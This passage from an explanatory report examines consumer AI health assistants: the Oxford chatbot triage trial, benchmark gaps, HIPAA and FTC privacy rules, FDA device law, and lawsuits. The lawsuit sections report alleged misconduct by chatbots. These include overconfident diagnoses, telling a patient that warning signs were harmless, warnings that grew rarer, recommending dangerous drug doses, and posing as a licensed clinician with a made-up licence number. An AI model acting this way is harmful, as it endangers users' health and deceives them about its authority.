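Sayres and colleagues then added a step in which the automated grader checked each answer and another model revised any it flagged. This cut time errors by 98% and failures to stick to the record by 89%. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the same grader found the errors and checked the revisions, and it would have missed the same things both times.

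### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

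Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient. The scenarios covered common problems such as pneumonia, gallstones and a cold, and emergencies such as bleeding around the brain. The participant then chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

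| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% |

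People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care, and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, though its odds imply that it still did so less than half the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

### How the right answer got lost

The table suggests two reasons participants missed relevant conditions. First, GPT-4o almost always named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario, but did so only about two-thirds of the time in conversation, mainly because participants left out details. Second, many participants omitted the right condition from their final answer even though the chatbot had mentioned it.

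Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which led the chatbot to give a narrow answer.

People leave out details because they don't know which ones matter. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a user who types only that they feel dizzy. If they also have weakness on one side of the body, they need emergency care, since this can be a sign of a stroke. If they skipped a meal and quickly felt better, resting at home may be enough. A chatbot should ask about these details, as a doctor would.

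The chatbots in the trial also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

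Communication problems do not explain all of the wrong choices, because the models on their own chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average. Even a participant who copied in the whole scenario and followed the advice exactly would often have chosen wrongly.

Connected records could fix part of the problem. If a user with chest pain forgets to mention an earlier blood clot, an assistant may find it in the chart. But a chart can't show that this morning's headache came on within seconds, a detail that helps distinguish a brain bleed from a migraine. Records also don't help a user decide which of three suggestions to take seriously.

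### Whether the result still holds

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now well out of date. Today's models are far better at medical reasoning, and OpenAI's training rewards answers that ask for missing information. We therefore cannot infer from the figures how people would do with ChatGPT Health or Claude in December 2026.

The trial is still relevant because lack of medical knowledge was not the main obstacle, and a model that already names the right condition 95% of the time has little to gain from knowing more medicine. Newer models would have to be better at drawing out details and making the most important advice stand out. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether models with higher test scores are better at either.

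The setting was also artificial, which could have made the chatbots' results better or worse. Participants had a written description of their symptoms, which real patients do not. But they were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully and take the answer more seriously. A repeat of the study would also need a different kind of control group, because search engines now often put an AI-written answer above their results.

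Any of the four companies could easily afford to repeat the trial with its current assistant. Data collection took less than eight weeks, and paying 1,298 people £2.25 each comes to about £2,900, before platform fees and staff time.

Evidence suggests that professionals have this problem too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each worked through 16 skin cases with help from a model that was sometimes wrong. The researchers had not mentioned the errors in the invitation. The help made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to trust the model when they shouldn't have. The researchers left out questions for which the model cited more than five passages, because the physicians would have taken too long to check them all. Few consumers are likely to check the links under a Copilot Health answer more thoroughly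 than physicians would.

People also consult chatbots many times over the course of an illness, which a single scenario cannot capture. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed patients in China who kept diaries of how they used chatbots while seeking care. One woman promptly saw a doctor after two chatbots told her her ear needed examining. Others used chatbots to compare surgical options or decide whether to go back to the clinic. The diaries are good evidence that chatbots influence real decisions, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the decisions were better.

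### What the standard tests leave out

To check whether exam scores would have predicted their results, Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions matching a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

Simulated patients were not much better as a substitute for real ones. Language models playing the participants chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the real participants. Their results for individual scenarios also predicted poorly where real people would struggle. The scripted patients that Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend for triage tests may have a similar weakness, because a script supplies clear answers that real people often fail to give.

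Rajkomar and colleagues also found that the six public benchmarks they reviewed rarely test conversation. In 91.9% of cases, the model answers only a single message, so the benchmarks mostly don't test the stage at which the Oxford participants left out their symptoms.

Besides lacking lab results and text from charts, the benchmarks include imaging reports in only 3.8% of questions. About 42% of the questions include some health data, but the largest share is wearable data such as step counts and sleep logs. Questions that combine several kinds of data make up 12.5%, and more than nine in ten of those come from one collection of forum posts. The people who wrote the posts had already picked out the relevant facts and put them in order, which an assistant with access to a chart has to do itself.

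Most of the questions (72.7%) carry little risk, so the dangerous ones have little effect on an average score. Preventive care accounts for only 2.7% of the questions, compared with 23% of visits to US doctors' offices, even though reminding people about overdue screening tests is one of the more obvious uses for a connected record.

### What a better study would measure

In the three main studies, Microsoft graded diagnoses of simulated patients, Google graded written answers, and the Oxford participants imagined being ill. None of the studies measured anyone's health or tested ChatGPT Health, Copilot Health, Health AI or Claude with connected records.

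In Microsoft's next study, patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. KSL reports that the study will test triage in emergency department waiting rooms. It should show how much accuracy the system loses when real patients replace the gatekeeper. But people in a waiting room have already decided to seek care, so the study can't show whether an assistant helps people make that decision at home.

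Apple and OpenEvidence, a company that makes an AI search tool for doctors, also announced a study in November 2026. The study could settle whether such tools help patients only if it has a comparison group and tracks their health. If it only rates the quality of answers, it will add to what Google has already found.

A trial of health outcomes would have to be large, because most health questions are not urgent. Suppose that 1% of users have a problem that needs prompt care, that 20% of those people normally wait too long, and that a good assistant would cut that to 10%. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 200 urgent cases in each group, or about 20,000 users in each. That is large for a medical trial, but it is a tiny fraction of the people who already ask ChatGPT about their health.

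## What privacy and medical device law covers

The legal protection people associate with medical records mostly ends when a record reaches a consumer assistant. After that, users depend on the company's promises, which are enforceable under consumer protection law and a few state statutes. Medical device law could require a company to show that its software is safe and effective, but whether it applies depends heavily on what the company says the software is for.

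### Whom HIPAA binds

HIPAA applies to health insurers, most care providers and the clearinghouses that process claims between them. It also binds their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them. A hospital must sign an agreement with each contractor that limits what it may do with the data. The Department of Health and Human Services enforces the law and can impose fines, but patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself.

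HIPAA's protection depends on who holds the data. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Axios that the law covers only data held by "certain people like healthcare providers and insurance companies". The same test result can therefore have much weaker legal protection on a technology company's computer than on a hospital's.

### A blood test leaves the hospital

Suppose a hospital measures a patient's HbA1c at 6.3%. HIPAA covers the result while it is in the hospital's chart. The hospital can use the result to treat the patient and to bill the insurer, but it needs the patient's written permission to give the result to an advertiser.

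The patient then signs in to the hospital's portal and asks the hospital to send the result to ChatGPT. The hospital generally has to comply, but it isn't responsible for what the app does with the data, as long as the app handles it on the patient's behalf rather than the hospital's.

A record aggregator that passes the result to the assistant also works for the patient, so HIPAA usually doesn't bind it for this transfer. If the aggregator finds the record through TEFCA, the framework's contracts impose privacy and security duties on it, such as getting consent and encrypting the data, but they don't make HIPAA apply to the assistant.

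Once the result is in ChatGPT, OpenAI's terms apply. OpenAI does not offer a business associate agreement for Health and says the product is not for use by organisations that HIPAA covers. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not call the January version HIPAA compliant. Microsoft calls Copilot Health a "direct-to-consumer wellness product" and says HIPAA doesn't apply to most such products.

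HIPAA still protects the hospital's own copy of the result. If the patient prints ChatGPT's summary and gives it to a new doctor, the doctor has to protect the printout too, but HIPAA still doesn't cover the copy in ChatGPT.

Companies can adopt the security measures that HIPAA requires without being subject to the law. OpenAI encrypts connected data and offers multi-factor authentication. These measures protect against hackers but don't limit what OpenAI itself may do with the data.

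### The same model under different rules

Anthropic and OpenAI also sell products to organisations covered by HIPAA. Anthropic describes the products in Claude for Healthcare as "HIPAA-ready". A hospital can use them to sort messages from patients, for example, and Anthropic then handles the data as the hospital's contractor. OpenAI's equivalents are ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians.

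HIPAA applies when a hospital sends a patient's chart to Claude through Claude for Healthcare, but generally not when the patient connects the same chart to a Claude Pro subscription through HealthEx. The term "HIPAA-ready" in an announcement therefore doesn't mean that HIPAA covers a Pro subscriber's data.

### Where Amazon stands

Amazon is harder to classify because it is both a shop and a health care provider. HIPAA applies to One Medical and Amazon Pharmacy, so it protects a patient's prescriptions, One Medical chart and messages to a One Medical clinician. HIPAA does not protect the record of a vitamin purchase in the Amazon store, even though Health AI can use that purchase in an answer.

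Records that Amazon gets from health information exchanges probably fall under HIPAA too. These exchanges mainly serve care providers, so Amazon presumably gets the records as one.

HIPAA's coverage of the conversation itself is less certain. When a One Medical patient asks about their chart in the One Medical app, the assistant uses a provider's records, so HIPAA very likely applies. When an Amazon customer with no medical records connected asks the shopping site about heartburn, coverage depends on whether Amazon runs the assistant on behalf of One Medical or as part of the shop. If the customer then sends a summary of the chat to a clinician, HIPAA protects the clinician's copy.

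Care providers must give patients a notice of privacy practices that explains their rights under HIPAA. Customers can check whether that notice or Amazon's general privacy notice applies to the part of Health AI they are using. Amazon's promise about advertising depends on the same distinction, because it covers protected health information from One Medical and Amazon Pharmacy.

### What the other companies promise

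The table compares the promises for the three assistants that mostly fall outside HIPAA. Anthropic's column covers only its January announcement, and the company's general privacy terms may address some of what the announcement leaves out.

| | ChatGPT Health | Copilot Health | Claude health connectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Not on synced data; chats that use it follow the user's setting | No | Not on "health data"; chats not mentioned |
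| Advertising | Synced data not used to target ads | No advertising or marketing use | Not mentioned |
| Sale | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Connected data | Keeps a synced copy | Not stored | Not mentioned |
| Keeping chats | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default | Not mentioned |
| After disconnecting | Deletes synced data within 30 days; past chats stay | Loses access; details in past chats stay | Not mentioned |

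Disconnecting a source does not remove its data from past conversations. If the patient asked ChatGPT about the HbA1c result and later disconnects the hospital, OpenAI deletes the synced result within 30 days, but the conversation still contains the number. To remove it, the patient also has to delete the conversation and any memory that ChatGPT created from it.

Microsoft's "Delete my health data" button removes the user's health conversations, Health Profile and connections. It also withdraws the user's consent for Copilot Health to collect and process health data. Microsoft says it won't sell the data to third parties such as insurers, employers and advertisers.

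An aggregator may also hold a copy of a user's medical records. In January, OpenAI told users that disconnecting their records would delete them from b.well, its partner at the time. Users of Claude and Copilot Health therefore have reason to check HealthEx's terms too, because a promise by Microsoft not to store records covers only Microsoft.

People may still see data that a company has promised not to train on. According to OpenAI's June privacy notice, a limited number of staff and contractors may access health data to improve the safety of its models, unless the user has opted out. OpenAI can also disclose data to comply with the law or prevent fraud, or as part of a business deal.

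### How OpenAI's training promise changed

OpenAI's promise not to train its models on health conversations was strongest when it launched Health to the public in July. In January, it said it did not train its foundation models on conversations in the health space. The June notice promised the same "by default". At the July launch, OpenAI said it would not train on connected data, or on conversations that used that data, "regardless of the model-training setting" a user had chosen.

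The July promise was still on OpenAI's help page after the company changed the permission prompts in September, but the version of the page that covers the Android release contains a narrower one. OpenAI still excludes synced data from training, but it may now train on conversations that refer to the data, and on content derived from it, unless the user turns off the general setting "Improve the model for everyone".

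In the HbA1c example, OpenAI won't train on the 6.3% result in the synced chart. But ChatGPT might tell the patient that their HbA1c is 6.3%, that it has risen since 2024 and that their steroid tablets may be partly responsible. OpenAI can use that conversation to improve its models unless the patient has changed the setting. The conversation may reveal more than the chart entry because it also explains what the result means for the patient.

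The wording on advertising is narrower too. In July, OpenAI promised not to target ads using connected data or conversations that drew on it. The promise on the newer page covers only synced data, with no mention of conversations in connection with ads. This may be careless drafting, and it is not evidence that OpenAI uses health chats for advertising. But some ChatGPT users see ads, so OpenAI should state which rule applies.

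The newer help page also refers users to the Health Privacy Notice, but the June version contradicts the page by excluding these conversations from training by default. Someone who relied on the launch announcement when connecting their records in July could reasonably believe that the stronger promise still holds.

Crawford warned about this problem in January, telling Axios that each company sets its own rules for collecting, using and sharing health data, and that inadequate rules can put sensitive information "in real danger". OpenAI answers that users control what they connect and can disconnect it at any time, but this helps only if they notice when the terms change.

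### Subpoenas and court orders

Axios pointed out that litigants or government agencies could also obtain health data from a chatbot through a subpoena or other court order, and that this matters particularly for people seeking reproductive or gender-affirming care. HIPAA does not prevent all such disclosures, but it sets conditions that a hospital must check before handing over a patient's chart.

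Connecting a medical record to a health assistant gives investigators another source for it. If a patient's chart mentions an abortion, a prosecutor could seek that information from the clinic or from the company that runs the assistant. The company may also have the patient's questions about the abortion, which the clinic never saw.

Courts can override a company's normal deletion schedule. In their copyright case against OpenAI, news organisations obtained access to millions of ChatGPT logs, including temporary chats that OpenAI was supposed to delete after 30 days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for a legal privilege for sensitive health and legal conversations, similar to the one that protects what people tell a doctor or lawyer.

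Until such a privilege exists, data is safest when the company doesn't have it. That gives Microsoft an advantage over OpenAI, though a court could still order Microsoft to produce up to 18 months of conversations.

### What enforces a promise

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal enforcer where HIPAA doesn't apply. It can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which include breaking a privacy promise. If Microsoft sold Copilot Health data after promising not to, the FTC could sue without proving that a health privacy law covered the product.

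The FTC's deception cases are strongest when a company has broken a clear promise, so a vague policy can be safer for the company than a generous one. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can order the company to change its practices and fine it for violating the order.

Weakening a privacy promise is riskier for a company than making a weak one from the start. The FTC has long maintained that a company needs people's clear consent before it applies a weaker privacy policy to data it collected under a stronger one. OpenAI's help page does not say whether the new training rule applies to conversations held under the July promise. If it does, OpenAI's risk would depend largely on how it informed users and whether they agreed.

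The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule adds duties for companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records. The rule defines a personal health record as an electronic record that can draw health information from several sources and is managed mainly for the individual. ChatGPT Health closely fits that definition because it combines hospital records with phone data for the user's own purposes.

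A company covered by the rule must notify affected users and the FTC after a breach, normally within 60 days. Sharing data without the user's permission counts as a breach, as does theft by hackers. In 2023 the discount drug service GoodRx paid $1.5 million to settle the first case under the rule, after the FTC accused it of passing users' health information to Facebook, Google and other companies for advertising.

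The rule would not necessarily stop OpenAI from training on health conversations, because using data inside a company differs from disclosing it to outsiders. A complaint about training would more naturally rely on the ban on deceptive practices.

Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires a company to get consent before collecting more health data than it needs to provide the service a person asked for, and separate written authorisation before selling health data. People can also demand that a company delete their data, and both individual consumers and the state attorney general can sue. Nevada has a similar law, but only the state can enforce it. In its June notice, OpenAI accepts that some data in Health may fall under both laws.

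Washington's consent rule could matter for OpenAI's new training terms, because ChatGPT doesn't need to train on a user's conversation to explain that user's blood test. The state defines consent as a clear, voluntary act, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. A setting that users have to turn off may therefore not be enough, unless OpenAI gets their agreement another way, such as during setup.

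California's medical confidentiality law can treat a business as a care provider if it offers consumers software designed to store and manage their medical information. ChatGPT Health could fit that description. In a state without such a law, users would have to rely mostly on the FTC and general consumer protection law.

### When software becomes a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. Depending on the risk, the maker may have to give the FDA evidence that the product is safe and effective before selling it.

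Companies word their disclaimers carefully because a product's intended use helps determine whether the law treats it as a medical device. The statement that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" is evidence that OpenAI isn't selling a diagnostic device. But a disclaimer alone doesn't exempt a product from regulation, because the FDA can also consider the company's advertising, its other public statements and the product's design.

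In 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Another covers some decision support software for health professionals, provided they can check the reasons for its recommendations themselves.

The exclusion for decision support doesn't cover software that advises patients. Congress relied on doctors to judge the software's recommendations, and most patients lack the training to do so. A program that tells a cardiologist a drug may be unsuitable and explains why may be exempt, but one that gives the same advice to a patient needs a different exemption.

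Patient software can still go unregulated in practice because the FDA chooses not to enforce device rules against some low-risk apps. These include apps that use a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise people when to see a professional. A chatbot does something similar in an ordinary health conversation, but it can also recommend a specific treatment or tell someone to wait, which is riskier than listing possible conditions.

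On 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, the FDA published revised guidance on wellness products and decision support. The wellness guidance gives makers of wearables more freedom. A wristband that estimates blood pressure without piercing the skin can now count as a wellness product if its maker doesn't promote it for medical use and it meets certain other conditions. In 2025, the FDA sent the wearable maker WHOOP a warning letter about such a feature.

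The decision support guidance relaxed a rule for software used by clinicians. The FDA had previously expected exempt software to offer a choice of recommendations. It now says it won't enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The change helps companies that sell to hospitals, but it doesn't extend the exemption to advice for patients.

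The wellness guidance is more relevant to the consumer assistants, mainly because it affects the data they receive. More readings could now come from devices that the FDA has not reviewed, and an assistant might use them for medical purposes that the devices' makers have disclaimed. For example, a wristband's maker may describe its blood pressure estimate as information for people interested in fitness, but an assistant might combine the estimate with a medical chart and suggest that the user has hypertension.

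Microsoft's use of the word "wellness" doesn't settle the question for Copilot Health either. The wellness exclusion easily covers advice on stretching before a run, but not a discussion of what a user's symptoms might mean, because that concerns disease. Microsoft has a better argument that Copilot Health only informs users and poses little risk, but it would then be relying partly on the FDA's choice not to enforce the rules.

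An FDA advisory committee is considering whether generative AI tools for mental health need review before they go on sale, according to *AI in Health Care*, a summary of recent cases and rules by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Such a requirement would probably depend on a tool's stated purpose, so it could exclude a general chatbot that people use for therapy.

### Winters v. OpenAI

Reporters at OpenAI's July launch asked about the lawsuit that Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor living in Florida, filed in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), dated two days before the launch, alleges that advice from GPT-4o contributed to the pulmonary embolism that nearly killed him in July 2025.

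Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, at first for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. He had long-standing gut and prostate problems and later uploaded X-rays and lab results. According to the complaint, ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and wrote him a recovery plan. It encouraged him to rest in a recliner and avoid too much movement.

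On the day of the embolism, he told ChatGPT that his groin was tender. It replied that this was "not something dangerous". Hours later he called an ambulance. According to the complaint, his doctors thought immobility had probably caused the clots.

It also describes how the advice changed over time. In October 2024, ChatGPT told Winters to consult a healthcare provider about numbness in his thigh. In February 2025, it interpreted his prostate test without that advice and offered to help with a treatment plan. Tech Justice Law, the nonprofit helping to represent him, argues that the warnings became rarer as the conversations grew longer.

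Winters makes eight claims. In four, he alleges that ChatGPT was defectively designed or lacked adequate warnings. In the others, he accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, engaging in unfair business practices and invading his privacy, and accuses Altman personally of negligence over safety testing. In the privacy claim, he alleges that ChatGPT interfered with his freedom to make his own decisions about his health, not that his records were leaked.

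Causation may be the hardest part to prove. Winters would have to show that staying in the recliner caused the clots and that he would have acted differently without ChatGPT's advice. He had been ill for years and had seen many doctors, so OpenAI can point to other explanations.

The licensing claim relies partly on a California law that bars AI systems from implying that a licensed professional is providing their advice, but according to the complaint, that law took effect around 1 January 2026, more than five months after the embolism. The complaint's examples for this claim also concern ChatGPT's confident manner and its use of his medical history, not a statement that it was a doctor. The claim has a firmer basis in an older California law against practising medicine without a licence, but a court would have to decide whether software, or the company that makes it, can break that law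 by answering questions.

Winters wants damages and an order to pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. He also wants OpenAI to program ChatGPT to refuse requests for diagnosis or treatment and to end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help. Ending the conversation could backfire if the user hadn't yet understood the advice to call an ambulance.

The request to pause ChatGPT Health is weaker than the claim for damages, because the product did not exist when Winters fell ill. The complaint links his case to the product by citing early research that ChatGPT products miss emergencies. ArentFox Schiff cites Mount Sinai's 52% figure as a sign that consumer AI may fall short of the standard of care, but does not mention that the figure rests on two illnesses. Still, Winters had given ChatGPT his records and received personal advice based on them, and OpenAI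 now invites users to do the same.

At the launch briefing, Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, replied that blaming chatbots alone for people's medical decisions oversimplifies those decisions. She repeated that ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. According to Fierce Healthcare, she also said that OpenAI's latest models correctly recommended immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoided unnecessary emergency referrals 99% of the time.

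Those figures came from OpenAI's own evaluations. They are in tension with the disclaimer, because promoting a chatbot's ability to recognise emergencies gives people more reason to rely on it for that purpose.

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable. California has combined the case with other suits over GPT-4o as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, one court in San Francisco will handle the pretrial work because the cases share questions of law and fact. In October, lawyers were still preparing to add new cases.

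### Other lawsuits and government action

Two other families have sued over deaths they link to ChatGPT's advice on drugs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes the case of Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose. His family alleges that ChatGPT recommended increasingly dangerous doses and combinations. ArentFox Schiff reports that the family also wants the court to pause ChatGPT Health.

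In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Stopping such medicines too quickly can cause severe seizures, so a good assistant would need to involve the prescribing doctor.

Such claims have little precedent. ArentFox Schiff cites a 2025 ruling in Florida that rejected a free speech defence for the output of Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters. Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January, which leaves fewer cases for higher courts to decide.

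Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's maker in May, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed medical professionals and that one gave a made-up licence number. This is a much clearer case of false credentials than Winters' complaint about ChatGPT's confident tone. ArentFox Schiff also lists new laws in Delaware and Tennessee that could apply to AI tools that diagnose illness or recommend treatment.

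The largest state action against OpenAI began on 14 October, when the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice and the encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

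Several of these cases object to OpenAI's collection of data from children, but none are about connected medical records. They matter for the health assistants because they rest largely on what OpenAI told the public. If the states can prove that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, they don't need to show that ChatGPT is a medical device or that HIPAA applies.

In September 2025, the FTC began an inquiry into how AI companions affect children and teenagers, and demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI. The inquiry could lead to enforcement, but it concerns emotional attachment to chatbots more than the accuracy of their medical advice or their handling of hospital records.
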